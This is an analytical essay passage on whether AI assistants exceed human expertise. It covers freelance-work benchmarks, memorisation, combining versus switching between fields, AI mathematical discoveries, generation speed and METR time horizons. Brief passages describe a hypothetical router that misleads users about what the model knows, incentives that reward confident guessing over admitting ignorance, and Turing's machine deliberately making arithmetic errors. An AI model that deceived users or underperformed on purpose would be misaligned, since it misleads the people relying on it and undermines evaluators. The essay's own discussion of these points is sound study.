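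Paid work is a harder test of breadth than exams, because a client wants a finished product. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had done the work for pay. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. The researchers left out physical work and projects that required dealing with other people.

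Each AI system received the same instructions and files as the professional. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best system in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

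A failure rate of 59% is weaker evidence that the Assistant is below human level than it seems, because the comparison is with many professionals rather than one. Mazeika and colleagues describe the remote economy as "an aggregate of diverse human specializations and skills". Professionals completed every project, so the human score is 100% by definition. If the 23 categories were the same size, someone who could do all the work in two of them would complete about 9% of the projects. An animator might also manage some design work, and could learn more with time, but one freelancer seems unlikely to produce acceptable building plans, games, sound recordings and statistical reports in more than 40% of cases.

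An ordinary freelancer with one speciality could have matched the best system's score of 2.5% in October 2025. The increase to 41.3% is therefore better evidence of breadth than most exam results, although the researchers did not test individual freelancers on one another's projects. The increase is not evidence that the Assistant surpasses the best professionals, because the Assistant only had to match whoever did each job.

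### The library objection

One objection is that an assistant's scores across subjects measure how much it has stored rather than how able it is. A university library also covers law, chemistry and poetry in dozens of languages, but that does not make it a brilliant scholar. Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist who contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, made a related point in an article from Texas A&M University (2026). He said that intelligence is also about "depth, context and specialized expertise", not just recognising patterns.

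Several findings support the objection. Skorobogat and colleagues found that over 96% of one model's mistakes in Bengali and Chinese on a multilingual exam of regional knowledge came from missing or wrong facts. Such an exam mostly measures what a model remembers. Some facts can also be hard for a model to retrieve from another language, as if they were books shelved in separate rooms. In 2025, models that scored over 90% on popular academic tests could complete almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, as one might expect if they had read about every profession without practising any.

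OpenAI's security tests suggest how much recall can add to a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test that used known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these in training, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39%. The new set may have been harder, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on high scores from tests that use old, public material.

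The same result also counts against the objection, because a library of older material would not help with vulnerabilities discovered later. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. If both models had relied only on stored answers, both should have scored close to zero on the new version.

GPQA addresses this more directly. Its outsiders were skilled people who could search the web, a far larger library than any university has, and they still got only 34%. To use a library, a reader has to know what to look for, understand the answer and apply it to the case at hand. An assistant that answers 96% of such questions correctly has done all three, though some of the 96% may come from memory, since GPQA has been public for several years. Humanity's Last Exam keeps some questions private to guard against this.

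Predicting new results depends less on recall. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, people and models chose between two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. Human experts did worse on average than every model in each of five areas of neuroscience. How hard people found an item correlated only weakly with how hard models found it (0.15), so the models were not just repeating the experts' judgement. If the models had not already read the abstracts, their advantage came from patterns in earlier research that someone using a library would have had to find for themselves.

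The objection also treats memory as separate from ability, which nobody does consistently when judging people. A pharmacist who knows thousands of drug interactions is a better pharmacist for it, even with a reference book on the counter. If that knowledge counts as part of a person's skill, it should also count as part of the Assistant's when the Assistant uses it to answer a question about a particular patient. The library objection is strongest against tests that only require recalling a fact, and has little force against an accepted building plan or a text that remains intact after translation through Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi.

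A library is better than an assistant in one respect, because a reader who asks for a book it doesn't own leaves without one, while an assistant often answers even when it doesn't know. When Humanity's Last Exam was launched, models gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that this exam, like most others, gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. A chemist who was asked about inheritance law would normally admit to not knowing and refer the person to a lawyer.

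## Whether the Assistant combines fields or only switches between them

A user who asks the Assistant about inheritance law and then about solvents gets two competent answers in the same tone. A predictor could produce them in two ways. It could switch between fields, answering the legal question roughly as a lawyer would and the chemical question roughly as a chemist would, in which case "the Assistant" is a name and manner shared by several specialists. Or it could combine the fields, answering as one speaker who has both bodies of knowledge and can use them in a single line of thought.

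If the Assistant only switches between fields, each expert it plays can stay at human level. Together these experts have no human counterpart, but neither does a hospital's staff, and the staff aren't superhuman just because no single doctor could replace them all. An Assistant that combines fields can handle cases like the river lawsuit, where one mistake in any subject loses the case. It may also connect facts that no author of its training text ever considered together.

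The Assistant can change voice between fields and still combine them. A patent lawyer who trained as a chemist reads a formula as a chemist and a contract as a lawyer, but is still one speaker, because what they notice in the formula changes how they read the contract. A test should therefore check whether one field influences how the Assistant handles the other.

### A question that neither specialist gets right

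Suppose a factory leaked a solvent into a well in 2015, and the well's owner sued in 2024. The law gives owners six years from when they could reasonably have noticed the damage. The solvent has no taste or smell and turns water yellow only after four years.

A lawyer who knows no chemistry might assume that the owner could have noticed at once, and conclude that time ran out in 2021. A chemist who knows no law might count nine years from the leak and also conclude that the owner sued too late. A speaker who knows both facts counts the six years from 2019, so the owner had until 2025 and sued in time. Because each specialist alone gives the wrong answer, a right answer is evidence that the speaker used both facts.

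The scores from the earlier chemist and lawyer example indicate what to expect on a set of such questions. The table is based on the assumptions that each score is the chance of knowing the relevant fact and that the two chances are independent.

| Who answers | Chemical fact | Legal rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist alone | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Lawyer alone | 25% | 88% | 22% |
| One speaker who scores 80 in each | 80% | 80% | 64% |
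| Chemist and lawyer passing notes | 90% | 88% | 79% |

A result well above 27% would rule out a single specialist voice, but the Assistant could still be switching between voices, writing one sentence as a chemist and the next as a lawyer. Once it has written "turns yellow after four years", it can finish the answer in a lawyer's voice, much as writing down the linking entity helped with the two-step questions.

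The test is easier when the user asks when the water would turn yellow, and when the six years therefore began, because the question already connects the chemistry to the law. It is harder when the user describes the leak and asks only whether the claim is in time, because the speaker then has to suspect that chemistry matters. A request for a plan of evidence is harder still. The legal standard of proof determines which laboratory tests are worth paying for, and the possible test results determine which legal claims to bring, so a change to the tests or the claims requires a change to the other. A relay could manage this with enough hand-offs, but it would then be doing everything a single speaker does.

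Testers also have to avoid questions that environmental lawyers have already answered in print. A hundred subjects, about as many as Humanity's Last Exam covers, form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Many pairs have their own specialists and journals, but probably few groups of three do.

### Why the Assistant seldom pleads ignorance of a whole field

Suppose a base model is continuing a conversation in which someone asks a housing lawyer for the boiling point of acetone. The answer, about 56°C, appears many times in the model's training data. But most housing lawyers don't know it, so the most likely reply is "I don't know" or a joke, and pretraining teaches the model to predict that reply.

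Post-training often rewards something different. If raters or automatic checks mark "I don't know" as a failure, the predictor scores better by modeling the speaker as someone who does know the boiling point. After many such corrections in many subjects, the best fit is a speaker who knows whatever the predictor has learned. Pretraining text already favors such a speaker slightly, because people who don't know an answer rarely write one.

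A simple scoring rule shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If *p* is the chance that the predictor's answer is right, answering pays when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With no penalty for mistakes, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1 point, the chance of being right must be above 50% for answering to raise the score, and with a penalty of 3 points, above 75%. The rule depends only on the information available to the predictor, not on what a lawyer would know.

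Developers now train assistants to guess less when they don't know the answer. For Llama 3, Meta's team found questions that the model kept getting wrong and trained it to decline them. As a result, assistants admit ignorance more often than the simplest version of the argument predicts. But this training teaches the Assistant to stop at the limits of the predictor's knowledge, which are different from the limits of a profession's knowledge. An assistant that declines to guess about an obscure enzyme and then explains tax law is more honest than before, but it still covers as many fields.

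This account is an inference from how scoring works, and it doesn't settle whether the Assistant combines fields or only switches between them. A predictor that has to replace a lawyer character who knows no chemistry can write a lawyer who knows some or switch to a chemist, and both get the same score.

### Alice, Bob and the router

Marks and colleagues describe a "router" view, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects which character learned in pretraining will respond. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to select whichever character holds a user's interest, even if no single character has that aim. The selection could be crude pattern matching even if the characters are capable.

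They illustrate this with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about those up to 2020. Suppose developers train the model to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to produce an Alice who lies, or it could use Alice for most questions and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user although no character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

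The user could tell the two apart by also asking, as part of the same question, who won the men's football World Cup in 2022. A lying Alice can name Argentina, but Bob cannot.

The same method works for fields of knowledge. A router that picked one character based on a question's opening words would send the well owner's question to a lawyer, who would miss the chemistry. If it picked again at every sentence, it would be the relay described above. Marks and colleagues expect a simple router to work poorly in situations very unlike its training, so switching should be easiest to detect when a question joins two fields that users rarely mention together. They present the router as one possibility among several and do not claim that today's assistants have one.

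### Looking for the Assistant inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs of one character or several. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose parameters are public. They listed 275 roles, including lawyers, jesters and ghosts, and had each model answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over its answers, which gave the role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

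The team then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction had theatrical or fantastical roles, such as bards and ghosts, at one end and analysts and consultants at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues used the name "Assistant Axis" for the direction from the average role to the Assistant.

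"Generalist" was among the five roles closest to the Assistant in every model, and "synthesizer" was among the five in two models. These labels fit the view that the Assistant combines fields, but they are weak evidence, since Gemma's list also included "specialist".

The models' answers to questions about themselves are more informative. When Lu and colleagues told a model to be a lawyer, it typically still described itself as a language model that could give legal advice. To get a specialist with a life story, they had to push the model's activity away from the Assistant end. Qwen then said it came from São Paulo when told to be an economist, and as a debugger it introduced itself as Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience. By default, a profession seems to be a task that the Assistant takes on. This counts against the simplest form of switching, in which the model answers a legal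 question by simulating a human lawyer.

The Assistant also stayed near its usual position during conversations about coding and writing. It moved much further in conversations that resembled therapy or in which the user pressed the model about its own nature. Its position depended mainly on the user's latest message, so a change of topic can move the character. However, Lu and colleagues did not compare subjects such as law and chemistry.

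They were studying character rather than knowledge. One of their questions asked how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, and the answer reveals little about whether the Assistant can use chemical facts while answering a legal question. In ordinary chats, the directions that separate characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in internal activity, and much of the rest probably reflects content. The Assistant could therefore have one consistent manner and still draw on partly separate stores of knowledge, as it seems to do with some facts it learned in one language.

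Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that the Assistant does not have to change character to know many subjects. They kept the activity in two of the models from falling below a typical Assistant level along the axis. Harmful replies to prompts that asked the model to play a dangerous role fell by nearly 60%, but scores on four ability tests, including one of general knowledge in many fields, did not fall overall. If the models had needed to move far from the Assistant's position to use their knowledge of some subjects, the restriction should have lowered their scores. But it applied to only one direction, so lawyer and chemist characters could still have differed along others.

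Post-training seems to have built the Assistant from a blend of human helpers already present in the base model. Lu and colleagues found the same axis in base models, and pushing those models along it made the speakers describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. Marks and colleagues cite a related study in which under 1% of the features identified in a model's activity were specific to the post-trained version. The evidence for a single character is fairly good, but it does not establish that this character can reason with everything the predictor knows.

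### Two literatures that did not cite each other

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers. Swanson, who was not a doctor, got the idea by combining findings from two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump together. The other reported that people with Raynaud's often have unusually viscous blood and sticky platelets.

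He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", because every part of the argument had been published but nobody had put the parts together. Three years later, a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in the cold in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

Answering this question took only two logical steps, and the difficult part was thinking of it. A million published findings form about 500 billion pairs, and a reader judging one pair per second would need nearly 16,000 years to check them all. Starting with Raynaud's disease and looking for anything that might help leaves only a million candidates, which would take the same reader twelve days. Someone who supplies a well-chosen problem has therefore already made the search much smaller.

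### Patel's question

A model that has read both literatures ought to be good at this. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery", as reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice when two symptoms had a common cause and pointed to a cure.

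An Assistant that only switches between fields would be like a group of specialists who never consult each other. It would pass exams in every subject but make no discoveries, which is roughly what Patel described.

Marginal Revolution's blogger replied in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but by early 2025 found this less clear. Around the same time, the AI researcher Abram Demski, answering a post by Cole Wyeth, asked for confirmed cases of models contributing new insights to science or mathematics. He started from an unconfirmed report that a model had solved a chemistry problem by generalising from loosely related ideas. Demski thought models could probably produce such insights, while Wyeth predicted that nobody would find a case.

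Patel returned to the question in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 conversation with Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He mentioned someone who had connected magnesium deficiency with migraine, which was another of Swanson's findings, from 1988.

Alexander replied that people don't notice most of the connections in their own memories either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few realise they share a root meaning luck until they read it in a dictionary. Checking a connection is much easier than finding it. Patel objected that some people do find such connections. The archaeologist David Anthony, for example, used related words for "wheel" and "horse" in Indian and European languages to argue for a common ancestral people, about a decade before genetic evidence supported him. Alexander thought Anthony had succeeded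 through years of work and a good sense of what to try, and that having all the facts in memory would not have been enough.

Kokotajlo asked what anyone had done to make models look for connections. He thought that people mostly hadn't built software to guide such a search, that larger models might do better, and that pretraining gives little reward for noticing connections. For example, if no author ever linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, making the link hardly improves a model's predictions of text.

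In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern pointed to two abilities that human researchers have and models lack. People keep learning from their own thoughts, while a model's parameters stay fixed after training. People's minds also wander, and they sometimes connect unrelated ideas without trying to. As a substitute, Gwern proposed a program that would repeatedly draw two random concepts from a store, ask one model for a link between them and ask another to rate the result. Good ideas would go back into the store and could form new pairs. Gwern guessed that this could make an answer up to twenty times as expensive, because nearly all the pairs would produce nothing useful.

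Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, suggested a further reason in a June 2026 conversation with Patel. When a model answers a question in one field, its context is full of that field's vocabulary and methods, so each token it adds is likely to stay in that field. A useful step into another field is therefore improbable. If Sanderson is right, a model could contain all the necessary knowledge and still only switch between fields. The low temperature that removes a weak chess player's blunders could also remove an unusual idea that would solve a problem.

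### From plane geometry to number fields

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture in plane geometry. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides one unit long are 7 points with 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^(1+*ε*) for any fixed *ε* above zero. The model found arrangements for arbitrarily large *n* that have at least *n*^(1+*ε*) such pairs, for one fixed *ε* above zero.

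The model's method came from a different part of mathematics, algebraic number theory. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, whose points correspond to complex numbers *a* + *bi* with whole-number parts. Some distances are very common in such a grid. For example, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid so that a common distance becomes 1 gives many unit pairs. The model replaced these complex numbers with members of larger and larger number systems, called number fields, and used results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable fields exist. It then turned the members of those fields back into points in the plane.

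In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked the proof. The nine mathematicians found it valid and wrote a shorter, simpler version that they verified themselves. In one example from their version, *ε* is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture.

The people who checked the proof had different specialisms. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem but wrote that he lacked the number theory to assess the proof in detail. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, knew the number theory but had little experience with the problem. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people later worked with another OpenAI system to improve the presentation.

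This is much better evidence for combining than high scores in both subjects would be. The problem was about points in a plane, so a router that matched characters to questions would have picked a geometer. In the model's published reasoning, a thought about why geometric examples might be very complicated leads straight to the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look". No user had suggested number fields. However, this was a research model, and it may differ from the Assistant that people chat with.

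The result also does not show that the model knew more than any one person. Mathematicians had already used infinite sequences of number fields to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres, so some people knew both sides. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, explained that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how mathematicians could have been capable of making the connection and still missed it for eighty years.

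Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints amount to *k* yes-or-no choices, an expert without them could try all 2^*k* combinations, which is 1,024 for ten choices and about a trillion for forty. Gowers guessed that the counterexample needed fairly few hints, the first being to look for a counterexample at all. He thought that AI has an advantage on such problems because it has encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics and can spend time on unlikely ideas.

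Sanderson gave Patel a second example, Erdős problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets, or sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. The AI's solution used a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, together with a function from the study of prime numbers. Sanderson said an expert who heard this idea would know how to continue, which makes such a connection much easier to check than an entirely new theory.

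### What changed by 2026

By June 2026, Patel himself said that AI had begun to make discoveries by connecting existing ideas. The frozen parameters and lack of background thinking that Gwern described had not prevented this. The blogger's remark about not having asked seems more plausible now, since mathematicians' lists of open problems contain thousands of well-chosen questions. But asking was probably not enough, because people had also asked earlier models hard questions.

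Patel guessed that developers had trained models on difficult problems that mathematicians designed to require two fields at once, though he said he did not know what happened inside the companies. His guess resembles Kokotajlo's point about training. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public data up to August, mentions a similar explanation, the shift towards training with automatic checks. If this is right, the predictor may have acquired the knowledge by imitating many authors but learned to combine it from rewards for solving problems. The argument for a human limit does not cover that second step.

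The survey found a sharp increase in reported software vulnerabilities and a likely but harder to measure increase in mathematical discoveries. It found no clear change in the pace of seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including Stockfish and the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. So reading widely is not enough to produce discoveries at the same rate in every field. The survey's possible explanations include how much people spend on each kind of search and how much companies keep secret.

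Successes alone are also weak evidence of how often a model finds a useful connection. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that ChatGPT was excellent at finding relevant papers and connections that Google Scholar missed. In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao described scattered successes among many unreported failures. An assistant that proposed a hundred links between fields and got one right would still be useful to a mathematician who could quickly reject the other ninety-nine.

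Doctors could not reject a proposed connection as quickly as mathematicians could. A proof can establish a connection in mathematics as soon as someone checks it, but Swanson's argument about fish oil was only a good hypothesis until researchers tested it on patients. Any link a model found between two medical literatures today would also need a trial.

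## Speed, and text that took its authors months

Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's last theorem. The two papers that contain it, one written with Richard Taylor, fill about 130 pages. A predictor trained on those pages gets the words in order but no record of how long they took. The training penalty for each token is the same whether Wiles wrote it at once or after a year of failed attempts.

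The predictor uses roughly the same amount of computing to produce each token. A good predictor will learn when a diary entry should begin with "Three weeks later", but it writes those words in a fraction of a second. Speed is therefore an exception to premise 2 of the argument for a human limit, which is that a character has the abilities of the writers whose text it continues. The character gets its knowledge and manner from those writers, but its speed depends on the hardware, so the same character answers sooner if a company moves the model to faster chips.

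### Ten thousand words

Typing a 10,000-word report at 40 words a minute takes 250 minutes, before any research. Forty words a minute is a generous estimate for someone writing original text. In a 1999 study at IBM, people typed 33 words a minute when they copied text and only 19 when they composed their own. A 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers found an average of 52 words a minute, but the volunteers were copying sentences. People read much faster than they type, at 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review.

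The table compares these speeds with those of several models, assuming that a token is about three quarters of a word. The speeds for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, and those for the next two models come from its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*. Mercury 2 was the fastest of 87 models in MEO Advisors' June ranking, *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026).

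| | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Time for 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person composing | | 19 | 8.8 hours |
| Person typing, as in the example | | 40 | 4.2 hours |
| Person reading | | 238 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | 2,340 | 4.3 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 3,015 | 3.3 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 | 3,555 | 2.8 minutes |
| GLM-5.2, without reasoning | 141 | 6,345 | 1.6 minutes |
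| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 48,375 | 12 seconds |

Even the slowest of these models writes about ten times as fast as a person reads. But the table leaves out hidden reasoning, the text that many models write for themselves before they reply. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes about 352 seconds to start answering a test question. If it reasoned that long before spending 4.3 minutes writing the report, the whole task would take about ten minutes. With ten times as much reasoning, it would take just over an hour, a quarter of the typing time.

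Tasks that involve more than writing take longer. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs.

### An expert with a year for every day

In 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra could write as much text as a person composing for eight hours a day would in 369 days. A model therefore already writes about as fast as an ordinary expert would if they had a year of thinking time for each of our days.

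No ordinary person can compete with this expert on a task due in one day. Without a deadline, a colleague of equal ability could eventually produce the same work, so the expert's speed doesn't make any single piece of it superhuman. This no longer holds for work that would take longer than a career, because the expert does forty years of thinking in forty days and 365 years of thinking in a year, which is more than any colleague could do in a lifetime.

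More time helps most with problems made up of many steps that the expert can already do and check, such as a long calculation or a large computer program. It also helps with anything the expert could learn by reading. A person who reads 238 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, can read about 285 books of 100,000 words each in a year. The expert would finish them in one of our days.

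Thinking faster helps much less with problems that involve waiting. If half of a year-long study is spent waiting for cell cultures to grow, the expert, who thinks 365 times as fast, does the other half in half a day but still waits six months. The study goes only about twice as fast. Clinical trials and elections have similar delays.

Problems that require an unlikely idea can also remain unsolved. On Gowers' measure of difficulty, each yes-or-no hint that an expert lacks doubles the number of combinations to try. If each combination takes a day of thought, the expert can try 365 in one of our days, which is enough to cover eight missing hints (2⁸ = 256). Forty missing hints would take more than eight million of our years. A better sense of which ideas to try would help far more than more speed.

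The Assistant also differs from this expert in what it retains from reading. After a year, a person has learned from 285 books, even if they have forgotten many details. A model whose parameters are fixed has to keep what it reads in its context, the text it can take into account at once. GPT-6 Astra's context holds about a million tokens, or seven or eight such books. To use more than that, the model has to work from notes or look things up again.

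### What a longer wait buys

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, so testers can measure how much the extra time helps. Artificial Analysis ran two models at five effort settings on an index that combines ten tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows the wait before an answer begins on a standard question, which is only a rough guide to the time spent on each test.

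| Effort | GPT-6 Astra: wait | Score | Claude Sonnet 5: wait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 s | 46 | 2 s | 24 |
| Medium | 6 s | 50 | 3 s | 28 |
| High | 73 s | 51 | 8 s | 32 |
| Extra high | 206 s | 52 | 23 s | 34 |
| Maximum | 352 s | 53 | 150 s | 38 |

Doubling the wait from three to six seconds added four points to GPT-6 Astra's score. Making the wait more than fifty times longer from there added only three more. Claude Sonnet 5 kept improving with more time, but its score at the maximum setting was still eight points below GPT-6 Astra's at the lowest, and it cost more per task ($5.09 against $0.82). At least on these tests, a weaker model could not make up the difference by thinking longer. The same is probably true of an ordinary expert working on a problem that needs a better one.

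The levelling-off may partly reflect the choice of questions. A model that has never learned the relevant anatomy can't answer the hummingbird question in Humanity's Last Exam, however long it reasons. On tests made up only of long proofs, more reasoning might keep improving scores for longer.

### From minutes to a working week

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR uses the time they take to measure each task's difficulty. METR then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model itself may need far less time. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several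 times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working year is about fifty times as long as a working week, so at that rate it would take about 20 months for models to handle tasks of that length.

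Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

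A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for them than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

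The horizon is much shorter for everyday work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. It also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such estimates would suggest.

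This difference arises partly because METR's main tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check, while a company's own work depends on earlier conversations and unfamiliar code. Neither result fits the idea that a model is like an expert who thinks faster. Such an expert could finish a year-long project in a day, but a model that writes a year's worth of text in a day may still fail at a task that takes an employee an afternoon.

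### The work that finished text leaves out

One possible reason is that single authors, like teams, leave most of their drafts and failures out of the finished text. A textbook proof that *x*² is continuous at 2 might begin, "Given *ε* > 0, let *δ* = min(1, *ε*/5)." The author found the 5 on scratch paper, but the book states it first and explains it afterwards. If *x* is within 1 of 2, then *x* + 2 is less than 5, so |*x*² − 4| = |*x* − 2| × |*x* + 2| is less than 5*δ*, which is at most *ε*.

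A predictor that reaches "*ε*/" has to produce a number that the author already had, as with the list of primes. It can calculate the number internally, or it can learn that proofs of this kind have a small whole number there and pick a likely one. The second method often gets a low penalty in training, but on a new problem it produces text that reads like a proof and may be wrong. A character can therefore copy an expert's conclusions and confidence without having done the years of work that justified them.

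Hidden reasoning lets a model work through a problem before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 23 on Artificial Analysis' index without reasoning and 38 with as much as it could use, so much of its performance depended on work that a finished answer would not show. Human text contains some examples of such work, in forum discussions and lecture notes, but developers also reward models for whatever reasoning leads to correct answers. The model then learns the work missing from finished texts through trial and error in post-training, and its reasoning need not follow the steps that any author took.

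This remedy works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that checking is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its own researchers to use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lack of examples may have contributed to these results, along with the lack of reliable rewards, because published papers describe tests that worked and researchers seldom write down why they abandoned the others. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest on the design task, rated "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. METR used too few tasks of this kind to show how quickly models are improving at them.

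### One author at many desks

A company can also run a thousand copies of the Assistant at the same time. An author can hire helpers but has to find and teach them, whereas each copy starts with everything the original knows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers often use coding agents in several sessions at once. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than this activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

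An expert who thinks 365 times as fast as normal can do a year of thinking in a day. So can 365 copies of an expert working at normal speed. If the work consists of 365 separate questions that each take a day at normal speed, the fast expert and the copies finish at the same time. But if each answer determines the next question, the copies can't start on the second until one of them has finished the first. Dividing up the work then saves no time, and only the fast expert finishes in a day.

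METR makes the same distinction when it defines a task. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. A long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Copies can also all attempt the same problem, if someone can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 94% of the time. METR's results for GPT-5, a model from 2025, suggest a smaller gain. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each mixed task was 50%, four attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 65%, and no number of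 attempts would raise it above 67%.

A thousand copies differ most from a thousand people on the tasks that always failed. People have different training, so one of them may know something the others don't. Copies can take different approaches because of their instructions or chance, but they all have the same gaps in their knowledge. They are most useful for work like searching a large archive, where the difficulty is the number of pages and any copy would recognise the right page.

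## How the limit moves with the character being played

A company could use one predictor to voice a thousand different characters instead of a thousand copies of the Assistant. The argument for a human limit assumes that simulated characters have the abilities of the people they imitate. If so, a simulated ten-year-old should fail at algebra that a simulated professor finds easy, even though the same network produces both. Researchers have mostly tested this with characters less able than the predictor, because they can compare those with real people. There are some interesting arguments about characters more able than anyone alive, but very little evidence.

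### A machine that gets its sums wrong

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since otherwise an interrogator could set it problems and it would be "unmasked because of its deadly accuracy".

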